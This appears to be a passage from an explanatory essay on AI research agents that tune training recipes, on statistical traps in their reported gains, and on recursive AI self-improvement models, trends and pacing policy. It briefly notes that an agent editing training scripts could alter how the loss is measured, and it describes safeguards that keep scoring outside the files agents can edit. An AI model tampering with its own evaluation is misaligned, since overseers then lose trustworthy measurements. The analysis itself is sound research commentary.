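and the share of it that is real is τ²/(σ² + τ²). With τ half as large as σ, the winner appears to lead by 2.8σ but is really only 0.56σ better.

Luck can also block later progress. If a lucky run sets a record 2.5σ better than its method's true average, a change that improves that average by σ has only a 7 percent chance of beating the record in one run. The search may then stall even though good changes remain.

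Re-running the leading candidates helps, but using the new runs to choose between them brings back some of the overestimate. If ten equally good finalists each get ten new runs, the one with the best average still looks about 0.5σ better than it is. The final figure should come from runs that were not used to make any choice. New seeds are not enough if every run uses the same validation examples, because a method may happen to suit those examples.

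The records of one real search show some real progress and some gains that may have been luck. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents improved three public training recipes. Each agent specialised in one part of the recipe, such as the optimizer or the data, and all of them could read a shared log of earlier trials. No human chose or repaired trials once a search had begun.

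| Task | Trials | Improvements | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf: model text within 16 megabytes and ten minutes of training (bits per byte, lower is better) | 900 | 36 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 |
| NanoChat-D12: train a small language model within 90 minutes (benchmark score, higher is better) | 200 | 5 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 |
| Airbench96: reach 96 percent accuracy on small photographs (seconds, lower is better) | 97 | 4 | 26.36 | 25.15 |

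Luck alone would produce some improvements, meaning new best scores. If all the methods were equally good, the nth measurement would set a new best with probability 1/n. With the starting score as the first measurement, 900 trials would produce about six improvements. The agents made 36 on Parameter Golf, which is strong evidence of real progress, but most of the gain came early. The last 700 trials added 20 improvements that averaged 0.00005 bits per byte, and one of them was only 0.000005. The agents' instructions described a series of changes below 0.0005 as a sign that a line of work was exhausted. Since each recipe was run only once, nobody can tell which of the late improvements were real.

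The Airbench96 recipe averaged 96.008 percent accuracy over ten runs, which clears the 96 percent requirement by less than one image in a test set of 10,000. If single runs have a standard deviation of even 0.1 points, the average of ten has a standard error of 0.03 points, about four times that margin. Of the 97 trials, 81 missed the requirement, so there were many chances for one to pass narrowly. The recipe is probably faster, but another ten runs could easily average below the requirement.

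### Repeating whole searches

Re-running a winning method measures only the noise in the inner loop. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran each of nine search methods three times from start to finish. They used *autoresearch*, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits the training code of a language model with about 50 million parameters. Each trial lasted five minutes, and each search had 24 hours of training time.

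Some methods could adjust only 14 settings, such as learning rates and batch size. These included TPE, which models where good settings lie, and CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that samples settings from a normal distribution and shifts it towards those that score well. Others were agents that could rewrite the whole training script. A hybrid method let a language model override CMA-ES on 30 percent of trials. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the best score from each search, in bits per byte. The starting recipe scored about 0.991.

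| Search method | Best score |
|---|---|
| Random settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Qwen3.5-27B adjusts settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |
| Qwen3.5-27B edits code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro edits code | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 edits code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

The language model that only adjusted settings had the most consistent results because it barely moved from its starting point. The untrained rule in the reinforcement-learning experiments was consistent for a similar reason. Among methods that made real progress, the agents did not clearly vary more than classical search. The standard deviation for Claude Opus 4.6 was 1.4 times that of TPE. With three searches each, the standard deviations of two equally variable methods would differ by at least that factor about two-thirds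 of the time.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that editing code with Claude Opus 4.6 still falls short of TPE. But the difference is 0.0002, about a tenth of either method's standard deviation, so the two are better described as tied. Each score is the best of about 300 trials, so it includes some luck. All the trials were five-minute runs of one small model, so the experiment does not show which search finds the best recipe for a longer run.

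Ning and colleagues compared ways of organising agents on Parameter Golf. After 200 trials, the specialists had reached 1.0731, ten identical agents 1.0745, and a single agent 1.0754. Specialists without the shared log reached only 1.0774. Each figure comes from one search, so if searches on Parameter Golf vary as much as the code-editing searches did, the specialists' leads of 0.0014 over the identical agents and 0.0023 over the single agent could easily be luck.

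The effect of the log is easier to believe because its cause is visible. Agents that could read in the log how earlier trials had failed exceeded the evaluation time limit in 19 percent of trials, compared with 61.5 percent for agents without it. The agents without the log recorded three improvements in 200 trials, no more than chance would produce if all the candidates were equally good.

### From cheap runs to expensive ones

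*OPTScientist* tested whether an optimizer found in small runs also works in a larger one. Four language-model agents proposed theories, wrote update rules, tested them and reviewed the results. They wrote the rules in a small programming language whose compiler rejects invalid programs before training starts. The search used models with about 50, 96, 201 and 514 million parameters. The final test trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps on about 3.15 billion tokens.

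The winning rule, RS-MR, adapts Muon. It brings the rows of the momentum matrix to a common size before orthogonalising the matrix, then shrinks the update in blocks where the momentum and the current gradient disagree. In the final test, it scored 0.7984 bits per byte, a 0.57 percent improvement on Muon's 0.8029, so the gain held when model size doubled. AdamW still trained the embeddings and some other parts of the model.

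There is only one score per optimizer, but the results give some indication of how much scores vary between seeds. The five best discovered rules finished within 0.00007 of one another. In ordinary training, even small differences tend to change the final score nearly as much as a new seed would, so such close agreement suggests that the variation between seeds is much smaller than the 0.0046 gap to Muon. This evidence is weaker if the five rules are nearly the same program, which is possible because they use exactly the same amount of memory.

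The best rule did not come first in the small test runs. *OPTScientist* warns that such tests can favour rules that are brittle or need a lot of memory. The file name of RS-MR contains the label "rank_008", which suggests that it came eighth in the search. The small runs were good enough to find a promising group of rules, but someone still had to test that group in a larger run.

Sometimes a gain depends on the test conditions. On NanoChat-D12, Ning and colleagues' agents found that the short-range attention layers ran slowly on their GPUs. They switched to full-range attention, which ran faster, and used the time saved to train on more text. This accounts for almost all of the 38.7 percent gain. On a system that runs the original layers quickly, much of the gain might disappear.

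An agent can also learn how the best settings change as experiments get larger. In *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a small language model is given the results of experiments that use little compute and has one to five attempts to choose settings for one that uses a lot. The larger experiments involved models of up to 7 billion parameters or up to 20 billion tokens of text. The measure is *regret*, the distance from the best known result as a fraction of the range between best and worst. Training the agent on such problems reduced its average regret from 0.247 to 0.035, with results averaged over three runs.

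Copying the best settings from the small experiments worked less well, because the best settings differ between model sizes. In the small runs, the best learning rate was 0.00195 for a model with 268 million parameters and 0.00069 for one with 429 million. In a stress test, Guo and colleagues gave the agent only small experiments whose best settings were the worst in the large run. The agent's choices became worse, but less so than those of an older method, which had a regret of about 0.43.

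The agent's explanations are a poor guide to its choices. When choosing a learning rate for a model with 536 million parameters and ten times as much text, it reasoned that larger models need lower rates, then estimated a rate between 0.00069 and 0.00195. Its reasoning implied starting below 0.00069 and adding a small increase for the extra text. The agent chose 0.00195, the best rate for the smallest model. This rate worked well, but a reader who applied the agent's stated rule would have predicted a lower one.

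The experiment also hides how much scores vary with the random seed. To save time, Guo and colleagues looked up the result of each choice in a table compiled from public datasets and some runs of their own, instead of training a model. A setting therefore returns the same score every time. If the best entry ranks first because of a lucky seed, an agent that finds it still gets the full score.

### Tests hidden from the agent

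A more direct check is to test the finished method on something the agent has never seen. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoGen, a generator that can produce about 99 billion problems with this kind of test. In a typical problem, an agent has to write a missing part of a training program, such as the loss or the optimizer. The agent can experiment on some datasets, and DiscoGen creates the test on other datasets only after the agent has finished.

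They tested three open language models on a fixed set of these problems, with three attempts at each. Between 52 and 66 percent of attempts produced working code. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, to compare the results with those of standard human-written code. The standard code led on average, and its lead over the best agent, DeepSeek-v3.2, grew from 98 points on the visible datasets (which corresponds to winning 64 percent of comparisons) to 146 on the hidden ones (70 percent).

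Goldie and colleagues see signs here that agents fit their methods too closely to the visible datasets. The evidence is mixed, since the standard code's lead over Devstral2 also grew, but its lead over GPT-OSS 120B shrank from 237 to 213 points.

Their second experiment shows more clearly that visible scores can mislead. Another language model revised the DeepSeek agent's instructions 30 times, based on 1, 5, 10 or 30 different problems. On hidden datasets, the agent's rating rose steadily with the number of problems: 965, 978, 991 and 1,067. On visible datasets, there was no steady rise, and the ratings were 955, 1,063, 935 and 1,047.

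In *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm in a research project, and it can run a quick test as often as it likes. The researchers then run its code from the start for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with a measure the agent could not use. The ten projects range from image generation to making a model forget things. A score of 0 means the model is useless, 0.1 means it does as well as one trained with the original algorithm, and 1 is the theoretical optimum.

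Over 290 attempts, the mean score was 0.166, but 124 attempts scored below 0.1, the score of the original method. Some of those 124 changes may have been harmless, because a change with no effect would score below the original about half the time due to seed noise. Each of the 29 agent configurations tried each project only once, so we can't tell from a single result whether the method was bad or the run was unlucky. The mean also makes a typical attempt look better than it was, because a score can fall at most 0.1 below the original but rise as much as 0.9 above it.

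More than half of the submissions that changed anything (141 of 263) kept the learning procedure the same and adjusted things like run length and model capacity. These averaged 0.126, while the 122 that changed the objective, the learning rule or the data averaged 0.226. Agents made these deeper changes far more often with more reasoning effort.

Testing on hidden data also limits how much luck can inflate a reported gain. In *LLMZERO*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let agents change reinforcement learning settings between phases of a run. The researchers chose the best strategy on 500 validation examples and reported its score on 500 others. The agents beat a grid search by 6 to 15 percent on four tasks. On a science test, they scored 58.5 percent and a competing agent scored 56.6. The sampling error of a 500-question test is about 2.2 points, so that lead is uncertain even though the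 strategy was chosen on different examples.

### Forecasting the course of a search

If progress followed a smooth curve, people could use the first part of a search to predict the rest. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, looked for such a curve in 10,469 experiments that two agents, using Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran over 27 days. The experiments trained models to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. Li fitted

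best score after N experiments = a − b · N^(−c)

to the 3,003 experiments that followed the last of several bug fixes. The fit gave c = 0.11 and an R² of 0.93, meaning that the curve accounted for 93 percent of the variation. With this exponent, halving the remaining distance to the limit a takes about 550 times as many experiments.

The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a best-so-far score can never fall and many smooth curves will fit it. When Li shuffled the same experiments into random orders, the average R² was still 0.81, and about one order in twenty reached 0.93. Li also fitted the curve to the finished search and did not use it to forecast later experiments.

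Over the whole campaign, R² was only 0.47, because the largest jumps came when people fixed bugs, and no curve through the earlier scores could have predicted those jumps. The best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925 in three days as people fixed four bugs. One had caused the software to evaluate 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data, and another had made it ignore the agents' choice of loss. The agents could write configurations and read scores, but they could not check whether the software followed the configurations.

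Li compared the agents with 172 random configurations. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. After 100 experiments, the gap had halved to 0.010. The comparison favours the agents because the count starts after the bug fixes, when they already had thousands of earlier results to learn from. The scores are also hard to reconcile with Li's list of the best configurations, where the highest score is 0.9245.

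The result may not transfer to similar tasks either. The 100 best experiments all used the same pretrained video model, V-JEPA 2. When Li tried 31 random configurations on another collection of collision videos, a different pretrained model did best.

### What carries over from learned optimizers

In both kinds of outer loop, short practice runs favour rules that make quick early progress. This bias comes from the score, so it remains even though the agent uses no gradients. Celo2 showed that a rule can still transfer from tiny tasks to large ones, and RS-MR is a more modest example of such transfer from an agent search.

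Variety in the practice tasks seems to help in both cases. Learned rules for reinforcement learning improved with more varied games, and the DeepSeek agent's instructions improved with more varied problems.

Research on agents also shares the habit of running the outer loop only once.

| Study | Repeats of the search | Test beyond the search's own conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Li | None | Random configurations on a second dataset |
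| Ferreira and colleagues | Three per method | None |
| Ning and colleagues | None | None |
| *OPTScientist* | None reported | A model twice as large |
| Guo and colleagues | Three runs | Larger models and more text, from stored results |
| Goldie and colleagues | Three attempts per problem | Hidden datasets |
| Chi and colleagues | One attempt per configuration and project | Longer runs and a hidden measure |

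Only Li's study fitted a curve to a search's progress, and none of the seven studies forecast how a search would go before it ran. Repeating a search also takes more compute than repeating the training of a small learned optimizer. Ten repeats of Li's campaign would take about 32,000 GPU-hours, roughly 500 times as many as ten repeats of ELO's meta-training.

Other findings do not apply to research agents. An agent that only compares scores does not use meta-gradients, so exploding meta-gradients and the methods for controlling them are irrelevant to it. The optimizers that agents write are usually formulas without a trained network, so they cannot fail the way a network can on inputs outside the range of its meta-training, although their constants may suit only small models. People can also read these formulas. For example, the code of RS-MR shows that its gates can shrink an update but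 never enlarge it.

Meta-training can alter the 197 numbers of a learned optimizer, but not how the computer measures the loss. An agent that edits a training script can change far more than an update rule, and it might change that measurement on purpose or by accident. Ning and colleagues therefore kept timing and scoring outside the files that agents could edit, and DiscoGen restores all protected files before the final test.

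## When each generation of AI helps to build the next

In the outer loops described so far, one system improves a separate one. Adam often trains the learned optimizer, and a research agent's language model usually stays the same during its search. If the improved system takes over some of the loop's work, an improvement in one generation can speed up the next, and a fault can spread the same way.

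### Learned optimizers that train learned optimizers

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, tried a small version of this. They used Adam in the outer loop to meta-train a learned optimizer on about 6,000 tasks, none of which resembled training an optimizer. They then replaced Adam with the finished optimizer and used it to train new optimizers of the same design from random weights.

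For 10,000 outer steps, the first optimizer trained the new optimizers about as fast as Adam did with a well-chosen learning rate. After that, the new optimizers got worse and diverged. The inner runs in the first optimizer's meta-training had also lasted 10,000 steps, so it broke down at roughly the length it had been trained on. It also needed a hand-written cap that kept every entry of the meta-gradient between −0.1 and 0.1. Without the cap it made no progress, which surprised the researchers because the optimizer already limited its own inputs.

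That experiment stopped at the second generation of optimizers, so it doesn't show whether gains would grow or shrink if each generation kept training the next.

In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) removed Adam altogether. Ten learned optimizers that started with random weights trained one another. About every three hours, the software compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one's weights, along with the optimizer that had been training it. It also occasionally switched trainers at random.

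At first the optimizers diverged or learned slowly. After some days they matched Adam using one learning rate for all tasks. Meta-training then sped up because better optimizers were doing the training. By the end of the ten-day run, the optimizers beat Adam even when its learning rate was tuned for each task.

This is a real feedback loop, but one run gives little evidence of how repeatable such loops are. The ten optimizers trained and replaced one another, so they don't count as ten repeats. A second run would need another ten days on 500,000 processor cores, or about 14,000 core-years. Selection also discards optimizers that do badly, so the population can improve steadily while individual members fail. Better training finds good weights sooner, but the loop can't accelerate forever because the optimizer's design is fixed, which limits how good its weights can be.

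### Forecasts that fail without chaos

Suppose the first generation brings a gain of 1, and each later gain is g times the one before. After n generations the total is

(1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g)

or simply n if g is 1.

| g | 3 generations | 10 generations | 30 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 164 |

The forecast fails because it depends so heavily on g. After three generations the highest total is only 22 percent above the lowest, but after thirty it is 17 times as large. The process isn't chaotic, since a first gain 1 percent larger than expected makes the total 1 percent larger after any number of generations.

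It is hard to measure g well enough from only a few generations. Suppose the first three gains are measured, each with a typical error of 10 percent, and turn out equal. The best estimate of g is then 1, with a standard error of about 0.07. Within one standard error of that estimate, the thirty-generation total ranges from 13 to 94. Measuring two more generations narrows the range to between 20 and 48, provided that g stays the same.

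### Gain, difficulty and delay

There is no good reason to expect g to stay the same. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a feedback loop whose strength changes as AI improves. Capability x rises as the cost of a fixed set of tasks falls, so halving the cost of every task adds ln 2 to x. Its rate of growth is

dx/dt = r · f(x) · e^(Φ(x(t − τ)))

Here r is the baseline pace of research, f(x) falls as further progress gets harder, and Φ is the help research gets from AI. The delay τ is the time an improvement takes to feed back into research.

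Three quantities determine the strength of the loop. The recursive gain a is how much an increase in capability could raise research productivity. Only a fraction χ of that survives testing, integration and deployment. The third, σ, is how fast progress gets harder. Burtsev combines them into

R = χa / σ

For example, if a = 6, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, a rise of 0.01 in x immediately lowers research productivity by 2 percent and raises it by 3 percent after the delay, so R is 1.5.

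To find out whether the loop is stable, Burtsev adds a small extra improvement ξ and follows it:

dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ)

where v is the current speed of progress. The extra improvement dies away if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. Because v multiplies both terms, hiring more researchers or buying more compute speeds up progress without changing which of the two happens.

The speed of research relative to the delay affects how quickly anyone could notice the extra improvement. With R = 1.5 and a delay τ of half a year, the extra improvement doubles in about 18 years at the pace Burtsev uses as a starting point, too slowly for anyone to distinguish it from ordinary progress. If research is very fast compared with the delay, the growth rate approaches ln R/τ and the doubling time falls to about ten months. The extra improvement then grows by a factor of R over each delay, so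 R has the same role as g.

Burtsev's scenarios start at x = 0 and have a ceiling at x = 1. The threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many kinds of work, is 0.5, and the threshold for superintelligence is 0.8.

| Recursive gain a | R at the start | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
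| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the second row, R never reaches 1, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the third row, R peaks at about 1.06 and falls back below 1 well before AGI. Doubling a from 3 to 6 cuts the time between the two thresholds from 11.8 years to 2.7 years.

These scenarios are not forecasts, since Burtsev says that no data yet determine a, the path of χ or the growth in difficulty. Burtsev sets r so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys. The model also reduces capability to one number and leaves out chance. Every scenario eventually levels off only because the model assumes a ceiling on x, with progress becoming infinitely hard as x approaches it. A new kind of architecture could raise the ceiling and start another period of growth.

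The loop can also span several companies. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each also passes on improvements worth 0.4 to the other. An equal improvement in both then reproduces at a rate of 1.1, so it grows even though neither laboratory could sustain it alone. Measuring R within a single company would not reveal this growth.

### Whether self-improvement has to level off

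Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, look at the ceiling directly. They consider an AI agent that revises its own work in rounds, with a quality score that can't exceed some limit B. If the score starts at V₀ and round t adds ηₜ, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

so the gains must shrink towards zero. With a start of 0.4 and a limit of 1, at most twelve rounds can add 0.05 or more. If every round instead kept adding at least some fixed amount, the score would pass any limit. They call this the *stationarity dichotomy*. Self-revision levels off as long as the set of changes within the agent's reach stays fixed, and it can escape only if that set keeps growing. Growth alone is not enough, because the gains might shrink anyway.

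The proof is short, and the argument depends mostly on its assumptions. It assumes that quality has a maximum. A benchmark score does, but the cost of a task can keep falling after the score reaches 100 percent. It also assumes that the set can grow while the model's weights stay frozen, because the agent can rewrite its *scaffold*, the tools, tests and instructions it works with. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation and use it in later rounds to check changes it couldn't check before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that the frozen weights still impose some final limit.

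Even if they do, the inequality doesn't determine when the gains will shrink. Ten rounds of 0.01 gains followed by a jump of 0.3 would satisfy it, and so would a smooth decline. The two papers therefore agree that a fixed limit ends acceleration, but neither provides a way to find that limit in advance.

The evidence from real agents doesn't settle the cause. On a benchmark of software bugs, each extra round of revision fixed less, and in 401 development sessions the amount of changed code fell from one commit to the next. But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools show the same decline. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment that would settle the cause by holding the model fixed and adding one tool at a time to its scaffold, but they have not run it.

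By this criterion, the ten optimizers that trained one another had to level off, because they could change only their weights. A research agent that edits training code can also change the design, so its reachable set is much larger and may keep growing.

### Trends in frontier models

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. METR (2026) had measured a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, which is less than fourfold growth a year.

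The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Extrapolating the old trend would have given about nine hours by November 2026, but public models reached as many as 27. METR also changed its tasks, which may account for part of the gap.

The trend holds up well under different analyses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out because METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people.

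Longer tasks are also harder to calibrate. If 50 tasks each take a skilled person 27 hours, attempting every task twice takes 2,700 hours. The most important research tasks often have no answer to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

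A smooth benchmark trend can therefore be a poor forecast of real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with figures from inside two companies, both at 80 percent success. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap for OpenAI was also growing, because its internal horizon increased much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If the ratio had stayed at 33, OpenAI's internal horizon would have lagged the extrapolation by a constant year and a half or so, assuming one doubling every 3.6 months.

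Progress has sped up on broader measures too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. The best score on that index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend and five points above the previous record. At the old rate, a five-point gain would have taken more than four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that score within days, so the jump was not limited to one company. Epoch AI had earlier found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

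### The share of research that AI does

None of these trends shows how much AI itself contributes to the acceleration. The most direct attempt to find out is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's data and interviewing employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't check that attribution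 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

For longer forecasts, the size of the speed-up matters less than whether it compounds. If progress is twice as fast for three years, those years bring six years' worth of progress at the old pace. If it is twice as fast in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, they bring fourteen.

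Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this process could compound very quickly. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so doubling the overall pace means finding better algorithms two to three times as fast. That takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done. Cotra settles on about ten times because good ideas also get harder to find, and Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

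Davidson (2026) is less sure in *Updates from METR report* and splits the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The recent speed-up is strong evidence for the first stage. It also rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent any acceleration, though a shortage could still limit acceleration later. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its stages, so a weaker second stage could offset a stronger first stage.

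In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. If February's figure is taken as 1 percent, a straight line through the two points reaches 90 percent around the end of 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches it in about February 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a new model might change the estimates even if the work stayed the same.

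Suppose that AI did a share s of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. Research would run 1/(1 − s) times as fast:

| Share done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 |
| 31% | 1.45 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |

An error of five points in the share changes the forecast by 7 percent at today's share and by a factor of two at a share of 90 percent. The formula is crude because it ignores the help that Claude gives on work that people lead, as well as experiments that take a fixed time to run, which would limit the speed at high shares. Still, unless a limit like that takes over, forecasts of the overall pace should become less reliable as the share approaches 100 percent.

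Aggregate trends may also become less smooth. Averages are steady partly because separate mistakes cancel. If 100 projects have unrelated errors of equal size, the error of their average is a tenth of a single project's. If the errors of every pair of projects have a correlation of 0.3, the error of the average stays above half of a single project's, however many projects the company adds. Projects led by the same AI model might well have correlated errors. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave 55 software bugs to 30 agents built on models from one company. On average, an agent failed to fix 36 percent of the bugs. If those failures had been unrelated, there would have been fewer than one bug in ten that most agents failed to fix, but most agents failed on 42 percent of the bugs. Leading research is a different task from fixing bugs, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for it.

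### A wait between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would slow this loop. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helped build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

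In Burtsev's model, such a wait lengthens the delay τ but doesn't change R, so it can slow a self-amplifying loop but not stop it. With R = 1.5, a half-year delay and very fast research, waiting an extra 60 to 90 days lengthens the doubling time from about ten months to 14 or 15 months. At Burtsev's slow starting pace of research, the doubling time stays at about 18 years. The wait therefore matters most when research is fast and generations are short, which is also when people most need time to test one model before it helps build the next.

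Testers may not have enough time. At the current rate, horizons grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in 60 to 90 days, so testers would always be examining a model that newer ones were about to surpass.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to the whole plan and called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

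It is also unclear what would trigger the wait. Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement, and even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at a doubling of the pace of progress. In the public version of an August 2026 report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

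Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' argument suggests another gap. A 90-day wait that starts when a stronger model appears would not cover changes to the scaffold, so the older model could do research with better tools during the wait.
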